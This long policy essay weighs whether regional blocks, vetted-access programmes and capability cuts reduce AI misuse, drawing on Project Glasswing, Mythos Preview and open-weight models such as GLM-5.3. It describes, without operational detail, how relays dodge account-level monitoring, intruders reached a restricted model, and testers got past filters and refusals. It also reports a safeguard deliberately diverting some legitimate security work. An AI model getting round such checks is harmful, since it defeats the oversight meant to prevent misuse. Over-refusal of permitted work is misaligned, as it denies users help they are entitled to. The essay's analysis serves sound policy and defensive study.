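Safety training and classifiers that judge a single request or answer still work, since each request reaches the model. But relays weaken monitoring that looks for patterns over time. Suppose a fraudster sends 60 requests for scam messages in a week. They would stand out if they came from one account, but a relay with 20 accounts might send three through each, mixed with a student's essay and a developer's bug reports. If the provider notices and closes one account, the student and the developer lose service too, and the relay moves the fraudster to another account.

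MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods that use or target AI systems, describes the same difficulty. Commercial relays spread requests across many accounts and several cloud platforms, which can make malicious activity hard to detect. MITRE lists possible uses that include distillation and writing targeted phishing messages or malicious commands for cyberattacks.

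Relays would exist without regional blocks, because low prices appeal to people everywhere and criminals like to be anonymous. But the blocks also send relays many harmless customers. SOCRadar, another security company, lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the users. Many of them would presumably open accounts in their own names if they could, at least if the official price suited them. A higher proportion of the remaining relay traffic would then come from people with something to hide, and a provider could reasonably treat it with more suspicion.

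A regional block makes misuse harder to catch if it drives impulsive or careless misusers to a relay, because they might otherwise have signed up openly and been easy to detect. Professionals would hide with or without the block. Nobody has published figures that show which effect is larger.

### Misuse from countries where the service is not on offer

Some of the people the blocks target have got in. In October 2026, The Record reported that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence operations. OpenAI had left both countries off its list of supported places since ChatGPT's launch.

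According to OpenAI, the Russian group set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know what they were part of. The group used ChatGPT to help forge documents, which it presented as leaks, and some of its stories spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian group invented seven journalists. Roughly a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under their names, including reprints, but the group's AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

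A front organisation of this kind can pass almost every check. If its local employees open accounts themselves, their network addresses, phone numbers, bank cards and passports are all genuine. Only the ownership rule would exclude these employees, and a group that hides its owners from its own staff is very unlikely to reveal them to an AI company.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with Claude. When it announced its new policy, it mentioned state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic didn't name their countries, so it's unclear how many a regional block should have stopped.

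Distillation is a more direct failure of regional blocks, because keeping Chinese competitors away from Claude was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for its ownership rule. In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned that AI companies based in China were copying the abilities of leading American models on a large scale by using the models' outputs, according to Markovic's summary.

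All these cases were detected, whereas an operation that gave up at the registration page would leave no comparable record. The cases show that determined groups can get past a block, but they cannot be used to calculate what share succeeds.

### Grounds for closing an account

Regional blocks also give the provider a rule to enforce, so their defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still want to keep them. Anthropic's terms require users to follow its Supported Regions Policy. A company in Shanghai that uses Claude through a subsidiary breaks the contract even if its use is harmless, such as help with spreadsheets.

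This matters most when the requests themselves look harmless, as they can in distillation. To close an account for harmful use, Anthropic must at least suspect that the customer has broken its *Usage Policy* (2026). It can also close an account on evidence that the customer is in an unsupported country, which is often easier to get. Team Cymru has given the affected providers the network addresses of the relays it found, so they can look for the accounts behind them.

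The argument is sound, but it depends less on a regional rule than it seems to. Relays also rely on pooled accounts and unauthorised resale, which a provider can prohibit everywhere. OpenAI has moved in this direction by screening outside services that give people direct access to its models, starting November 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A rule like this applies to relays in both Texas and Shenzhen, and it doesn't block a student who would rather have an ordinary account.

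Defenders also argue that a block makes misuse harder. Relay prices show that it need not make misuse more expensive, but a relay user's account may stop working at any moment, and the relay's owner may be reading the requests. These risks probably matter more to a company with trade secrets or a laboratory doing military work than to a student writing an essay, so in this respect the block burdens some of its intended targets more than bystanders. However, a state agency can avoid exposing its requests to an outside relay owner by running its own relay with free software.

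### The cost to honest users

Most people in a blocked place have done nothing wrong. Bao and colleagues' list of restricted places includes Hong Kong and Macau, which OpenAI had excluded along with mainland China since November 2022. Unlike a lecturer in Singapore, who can open an account, a lecturer in Hong Kong who wants help with a grant application has to find another model, trust a stranger's relay with the text, or do without.

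The same list shows that a country's exclusion may have little to do with how dangerous its people are. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of Ukraine in February 2023, to Saudi Arabia that August, and to Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. It seems unlikely that misusers in all five countries had become less dangerous within a year. Until then, honest users there spent months without legal access to a service that people across the border could use.

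Stricter checks may also exclude people the rules allow. In late October 2026, Meduza reported that Claude users said they had lost their accounts after an identity check showed a Russian passport. EconoTimes reported that some Chinese users described closures after showing a passport, while others could still use Claude. These reports rely on what users said, and Anthropic may have had other evidence against them, such as logins from Moscow or Beijing.

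The policy, as Meduza describes it, restricts access by location and company ownership, not nationality. A Russian programmer who lives in Berlin and works for a German-owned company may use Claude, but a German who works in Moscow may not. A passport shows the programmer's citizenship, but not where they live now or who employs them. If Anthropic did close accounts based on a passport alone, it shut out emigrants whom its rules permit, and the same check would have admitted the Latin American staff of a Russian front company.

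## Does admitting only approved users work better?

Unlike language limits and regional blocks, approved-user access requires a developer to know who its users are. The developer can then keep a record of the requests from each user's account and close the account of anybody who breaks the rules.

All this assumes that the person who passed the check is the one using the account. Suppose a hospital's security engineer gets approval:

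| Who is using the model | Does the developer know who it is? | Can it record the requests? | Can it end the access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | yes | yes | yes |
| A colleague with the engineer's login | no | yes, under the engineer's name | yes, but the engineer loses access too |
| A thief with the engineer's password | no | yes, under the engineer's name | yes, once somebody notices |
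| Anyone with a copy of the model | no | no | no |

When someone uses a shared or stolen login, the developer can't identify them by it but still has a record of the account's activity and can cut off its access. These help only if somebody examines the record and notices that something is wrong.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a much smaller version first and larger ones in May and August, while a few partner institutions studied the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained and published a model of the same size. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but GPT-2's writing was so unreliable that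 an earlier release might not have led to much.

Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023 with LLaMA, the forerunner of Llama 2. Researchers had to apply for the model's weights (its parameters), and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on an online forum, where anyone could download them.

Meta gave each approved researcher a complete working copy of the model, so a single leak ended the restriction. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it couldn't see who was running them or switch them off. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers risks less with each approval, because users receive only the model's answers. If a login leaks, the developer can close the account.

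### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tests had missed despite running the faulty line of code five million times.

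Finding and exploiting such flaws used to take rare expertise. Anthropic feared that models like this one would make attacks more frequent and more destructive, and it expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models soon. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

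In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, chosen largely for how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, far more than the programme covered. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

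### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's advantage over other models and distinguished the skill of finding a software flaw from that of writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in one simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

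The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a very large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE said some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity.

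If Epoch AI is right, the restriction hindered attackers more than it hindered the defenders it excluded. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos Preview's biggest lead over other models was in writing them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and they could already do much of that with generally available models. Excluded defenders still lost something, because writing an exploit is a good way to prove that a suspected flaw is real, and Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors.

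### Intruders on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), so the access was very probably real. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's own systems.

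The press accounts agree that the group got in through a member who worked for a contractor with legitimate access to Anthropic's systems. Fortune (2026) adds that the group located the model partly from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* mentions shared accounts at outside firms that tested security for Anthropic.

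The group reportedly wanted to try the model and did not use it for attacks. But the incident counts against relying on logging requests and withdrawing access. According to techyes, a reporter discovered the group's access before Anthropic did, and Fortune wrote on April 23, two days after Bloomberg's story, that the group could still use the model. Anthropic had not closed the accounts in 16 days, despite any records it had of the group's requests.

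One group of curious intruders is a minor problem compared with the 80,000 relays that Team Cymru counted around ordinary models, but nobody knows whether it was the only group. The comparison also favours Anthropic because the programme then had only about 50 members. Those organisations still had many employees and suppliers, and Anthropic had not checked each of them. The partners who joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't link that condition to the intrusion.

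### From approved models to approved requests

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that to its knowledge no developer, including itself, had built them yet. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 sent some requests about security and biology to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also be diverted.

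The two announcements are hard to reconcile fully. Anthropic may have decided to accept safeguards that diverted too many requests in place of ones that were both strong and precise. Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days, which suggests that the earlier caution had some basis, though Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was.

In April, approval determined who could use the model at all, but it now mostly determines whose requests get past the filters on models that anybody can buy. On October 6, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, covering its Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

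By then, Anthropic's ordinary products had the ability it had reserved for about 50 organisations. On CyScenarioBench, a set of hacking tasks that a model must complete from start to finish, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The tasks may have changed between the two tests, but the difference is large. Anthropic now relies on the filter to stop a criminal with an Opus subscription from using this ability.

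### What applicants have to accept

Customers on any paid plan, including individual subscribers, can apply to the security programme, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Cycode, a security company in the programme, explains that Anthropic lets approved users do work that attackers and defenders have in common, such as exploiting a flaw to test a system, but still blocks work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

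Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them for misuse. This record distinguishes vetting from a language limit, but Anthropic doesn't have it for every user. It is building a way to monitor data that stays in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible security customers with agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing can keep those agreements while using Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic has no stored record for some approved users of its most capable hacking model.

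OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its more permissive models, Axios reports. It restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to such users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Individuals can join too, and the blogger George Liu describes joining OpenAI's programme and applying to Anthropic's (Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). A programme open to individual subscribers reaches many more honest defenders than Glasswing did, but the company running it must also vet far more applicants it doesn't know, each with less of a reputation to lose than Microsoft.

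OpenAI also announced a programme for vetted life scientists alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program. Most scientists probably lose little without approval. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. But an average can hide a large loss for the few who work on dangerous pathogens.

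The case for vetting is different in biology because vulnerabilities there can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. A seven-month head start would do much less good, so a restriction on biological help has to last longer.

### Who should choose

The security technologist Bruce Schneier objects that a company should not make decisions like these alone. The journalist Kelsey Piper had a related worry, which Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes: "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)

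Anthropic's choices about whom to admit had public consequences from the start. According to techyes, the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, had Mythos Preview in April, while CISA, which helps defend civilian infrastructure, did not. Membership presumably gave Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, an advantage over competitors that Anthropic hadn't picked.

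Anthropic replies that defenders needed time to fix their software before attackers had similar models. This doesn't quite answer Schneier, because an outside body could have given defenders the same head start. Anthropic accepts part of the objection, since it suggested from the beginning that an independent organisation might eventually take over such work. Its best defence is probably that setting up this organisation in April would have used up much of the head start.

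Government decisions can also go badly. After the export order of June 12, American defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations, with the government's approval.

### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

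| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches. If it stopped reporting new flaws altogether, maintainers working at the same pace would need

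4,458 ÷ (532 ÷ 164) ≈ 1,374 days,

or nearly four years, to clear the backlog. Some will have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, so the true figure is probably better than this. The count also leaves out the partners' own products. In those, paid staff can make the repairs, and partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a report reposted on longform.social. Anthropic has since begun to pay for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software.

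An outside check in September found a less favorable result. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, had been fixed. That percentage is probably too low, because the 26,153 appears to be a count of what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls "candidates", meaning every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces before anyone has checked it. Of the 2,736 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, 7.4% had been fixed.

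Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's records are inconsistent. Its dashboard reported 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202. The severity ratings are doubtful too. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Epoch AI had named better judgement of severity as one of Mythos Preview's real advantages, and the model may well judge severity better than earlier models while still exaggerating it.

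In 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Some of those flaws may have disappeared by luck when a programmer rewrote the code, but someone else had presumably found the others. Attackers can find flaws this way too, so keeping a flaw private while it waits in a queue doesn't make it safe.

A patch protects nobody until people install it, so the number of patches doesn't show whether the head start worked. Better evidence would be the share of vulnerable computers that had the update before attackers got a comparable model, and the number of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited first. It would also help to compare break-ins at partner organisations with those at similar organisations that Anthropic hadn't admitted, though partners are unusually attractive targets and might do worse for that reason alone.

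The time available was always short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. At the start of November, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

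## Do imperfect barriers still reduce total misuse?

Every kind of barrier described so far has let some people through, including the approval process for Mythos Preview. An imperfect barrier can still reduce harm if the people it stops would have done real damage and don't do it with another model instead.

### Adding up the harm

For each kind of misuser, three numbers matter: how many people try (*n*), the share who still get through (*s*), and the harm each of them does (*h*). Total harm is the sum over all kinds:

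*H* = *n*₁*s*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂*h*₂ + …

In an invented example, a model attracts 1,000 casual misusers, who each do 1 unit of harm, and 10 organised groups, which each do 1,000 units. A barrier stops 80% of the casual misusers and 5% of the organised groups, or half a group on average.

| | Casual | Organised | All misusers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 11,000 |
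| Barrier | 200 | 9.5 | 209.5 | 9,700 |
| Barrier, and half of those stopped use another model | 600 | 9.75 | 609.75 | 10,350 |

The barrier cuts the number of misusers by 79% but the harm by only 12%. If half of the people it stops go to another model and do as much harm there, the reductions shrink to 40% and 6%, though the developer's own records would still show 79% fewer misusers.

Stopping a few more organised groups would prevent far more harm than stopping the remaining casual misusers. If the barrier stopped 13% of the groups instead of 5%, it would prevent another 800 units of harm, as much as it already prevents by turning away 800 casual misusers.

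These results depend heavily on how much more harm an organised group does than a lone misuser. One spiteful person can do nearly as much damage as a gang with sexual images of a classmate, so in such cases an organised group might do only 10 units of harm. The same barrier would then reduce total harm from 1,100 units to 295, or by 73%. A waiting list or a sign-up form might therefore be worthwhile against harassment but almost useless against espionage.

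The last row of the table also assumes that casual and organised misusers switch equally often and lose nothing by it. A more general formula for the harm prevented is

*n* × *b* × *h* × (1 − *d* × *q*),

added up over the kinds of misuser. Here *b* is the share the barrier stops, *d* is the share of those who switch to another system, and *q* is the harm they do there as a fraction of what they would have done. An organised group has more reason to switch than somebody acting on impulse. If every organised group that the barrier stopped switched without loss, but only a quarter of the casual misusers did, the barrier would prevent 600 units of harm, all of it casual.

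### What small obstacles do elsewhere

Since AI companies don't publish these shares, the best measurements of how people respond to leaky barriers come from censorship, piracy and ordinary crime.

Anyone in China with a VPN can get past the country's internet censorship. Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that the censorship still works on most people because even a small cost or delay puts them off information they only mildly want. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether access was the main obstacle by giving university students in Beijing a free tool for getting past the censorship. Free access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged them to read foreign news for a while, many kept reading it afterwards.

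This supports using modest barriers against people with little interest in what they block. But people with little interest in misusing a chatbot probably wouldn't have done much harm with it, so the finding mostly concerns the smaller part of the total harm. Roberts also describes an important exception. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many people who already relied on it got VPNs, which also gave them access to other blocked sites. The Chinese scientists in Bao and colleagues' study seem to have been similarly determined.

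Studies of piracy show that enforcement can deter people even when pirated copies remain easy to get. In April 2009, a new Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared files illegally. Adermon and Liang (*Piracy and Music Sales*, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that the law reduced internet traffic by about a sixth over the first six months, while music sales rose. Both effects then largely disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. Reimers (*Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, 2016) found that e-book sales rose by at least 14% when publishers paid a company to get pirated copies taken down.

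The piracy results may overstate how much barriers reduce AI misuse, because a deterred pirate can buy the song or book, but a fraudster has no lawful substitute for fraud. The Swedish case also suggests that a developer can't expect people to keep obeying a rule if it seldom closes accounts for breaking that rule.

Criminologists have studied displacement most directly. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular place. Across 574 observations in those evaluations, crime appeared to have moved in 26%, and in 27% it also fell in places or categories the measure didn't cover. When some crime does move, the amount tends to be smaller than the reduction, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police.

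The percentages are rough. The reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the counts only as a general guide. The percentages also don't mean that 26% of offenders moved. Still, they are a good reason to doubt that everyone a barrier stops will carry on elsewhere.

The comparison with AI is weakest here. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find another, learn who is at home and risk being seen, while someone who loses a chatbot account can paste the same request into a different model within minutes. Burglars may also avoid a neighbouring street because they don't know how far the new precautions extend, but a person who downloads a model can privately test what it will do.

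### Switching to a model that nobody can withdraw

How much a misuser loses by switching depends mainly on how good the unrestricted alternatives are. The most important of these are open-weight models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so how long a restriction can delay misuse depends partly on when the developer imposes it.

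Hacking ability can spread at a different pace from general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers one of the same models, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

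| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 in December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The figures differ on whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability, but they come from different tests, so a difference of a month or two means little. In all of them, open models trail the best closed model by months rather than years. Restricting the best closed model therefore delays an unsupervised misuser by roughly two to seven months, unless open models stop improving.

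Restrictions do nothing to delay a great deal of misuse, because open models are already capable enough for it. Someone who wants a convincing scam letter, for example, doesn't need the best model of 2026 and can use an open one that has been available for years. Restrictions delay only misuse that requires abilities open models don't yet have.

Running the best open models takes more than a download, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. A casual misuser would need to find a company that rents access to it, and that company might impose its own rules. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year or less. By that measure, an amateur working alone waits longer for a comparable model than a group that can rent computers.

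A well-funded group might save money by switching models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also less capable, but an attacker could afford 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused AISI's tasks, and when it did, the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

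Nobody has shown how many banned users make this switch. A company that closes an account usually can't see what its owner does next, and no developer can monitor a model running on somebody else's computer. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use open models to run teams of hacking agents in private, but this is a forecast, not a report of criminals who have switched.

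The clearest evidence that misuse can persist on open models concerns images. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people used a closed Microsoft model to make fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift. Microsoft quickly fixed the problem. People were also widely using offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and no company could apply a similar fix. Even in this case, nobody tracked whether individual users moved from one model to the other.

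### What a few months are worth

A delay is most valuable when defenders can use the restricted model while attackers wait. Suppose attackers could use a new hacking ability to cause 100 units of harm a month, and defenders with the same ability could make repairs that lower the monthly harm by 10 units each month. If both sides start together, the monthly harm is 100, then 90, then 80, and so on, for a total of 550. If defenders start six months earlier, the monthly harm starts at 40 and the total is only 100.

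| Monthly reduction from repairs | No head start | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 550 | 280 | 100 |
| 2 units | 2,550 | 2,256 | 1,980 |

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why the speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. A six-month head start prevents 82% of the harm when defenders make repairs quickly and 22% when they make them slowly. Slow defenders avoid more harm in absolute terms (570 units against 450) because attackers lose six of their most damaging months, but most of the damage still occurs.

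A restriction that keeps out defenders as well as attackers gives defenders no head start. If neither side has the ability for six months and both then get it at the same time, the total of 550 units is delayed but not reduced. Regional blocks have this weakness in the blocked countries, because they shut out defenders there too.

The first large test of restricting a model's audience was Mythos Preview, which was given to selected defenders in April 2026. On August 14, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It released the weights later that month. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that malicious actors now had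 access to a model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. In one test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

That evidence suggests the head start lasted less than five months. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and one of them published its model less than three months later.

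Z.ai's two weeks of work on safeguards achieved very little. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison, but the GLM-5.3 result fits AISI's experience with other open models, whose safeguards hardly hindered testers.

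Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with helping defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before such models arrived. But only 12% of the reported open-source flaws were known to be patched by early November, so the table's slow row is probably more accurate for that software.

A security fix to an open-source program can help attackers until users receive it, because anyone can read the change and see where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six Firefox releases after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. If software makers used a head start to write patches but not to deliver them faster, attackers would still have this opening.

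### A limit that travels with the model

Moonshot tried to restrict the ability itself instead of access to it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

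| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

In the sum at the start, barriers to access lower *s*, the share who get through, while this measure lowers *h*, the harm each person can do. It applies equally to an intelligence service and a bored teenager, and a VPN or false name doesn't get around it because every copy of the model has the same limit.

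The cuts had little effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3, perhaps because finding and exploiting flaws depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to preserve. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model, which solved 85.7% of the tasks, so the cuts lowered the best score among these open models by only 4.8 percentage points.

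The limit would have mattered more if DeepSeek had made similar cuts. One developer acting alone can't reduce attackers' capabilities below what the best unrestricted model gives them. The same is true of refusals and regional blocks on closed models, though if a closed model is well ahead of the rest, these restrictions can at least delay attackers' access to equal capabilities.

Someone with enough money could also train the missing skills back into the model, though this is probably harder than removing a model's refusals because they would have to supply the material that Moonshot left out. Leaving out that material also means the model is less able to help defenders.

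### What each side makes of the delay

Supporters of restrictions can point to the past year as a case where delay worked. Defenders got the most dangerous hacking ability first and used it to find thousands of flaws, and the open-weight equivalent came months later. That gap is shrinking, which is a reason to use the time better. AISI, which treats the gap as preparation time, measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

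Critics see the same gap as proof that the effort should go elsewhere. Uren (2026) takes this view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreeing with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users, so organisations should prepare to face them. The argument is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against temporary ones, which could give organisations the time they need to prepare.

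The two sides also disagree about how much harm open models have done so far. In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models did, or even more than tools without AI. They were writing about models comparable to Llama 2, which couldn't do anything like what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox.

By October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Lambert reconsidered after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures later that month, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) interprets the disclosures as a sign that the risks had begun to materialise, but also sees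 the strain on security teams as evidence that defenders were doing their job.

The quiet month and the busy one are both weak evidence. Serious attacks using GLM-5.3 could have happened without anyone attributing them to it. A surge in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding more flaws, as the head start was meant to help them do.

### The missing measurement

To settle the question, researchers would need to measure misuse before and after a restriction, and compare the change with the change in a group the restriction didn't affect. Kreitmeir and Raschky did this for programmers' output when Italy blocked ChatGPT. An equivalent study of misuse would be much harder, partly because people hide their misuse.

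Displacement can ruin the comparison. Take two chatbot services with 100 misusers each. One introduces a restriction, and 20 of its misusers move to the other. With the second service as the comparison group, Kreitmeir and Raschky's calculation would give:

(80 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −40.

The restriction appears to have removed 40 misusers, but there are still 200, and the harm may not have changed. Adermon and Liang largely avoided this problem because a Swedish file sharer was unlikely to move to Norway to escape the new law. A study of AI misuse would have to track the restricted service, the services people might switch to, and users or places that the restriction could hardly have affected.

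A study of total misuse would also have to count harm in the world, such as successful break-ins or money lost to fraud. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Vietnam in November 2023, researchers could have compared reports of scams in Vietnamese with those in languages whose speakers had access all along. The result would have been imprecise, because Vietnamese speakers abroad could already use ChatGPT and people in Vietnam could already use VPNs.

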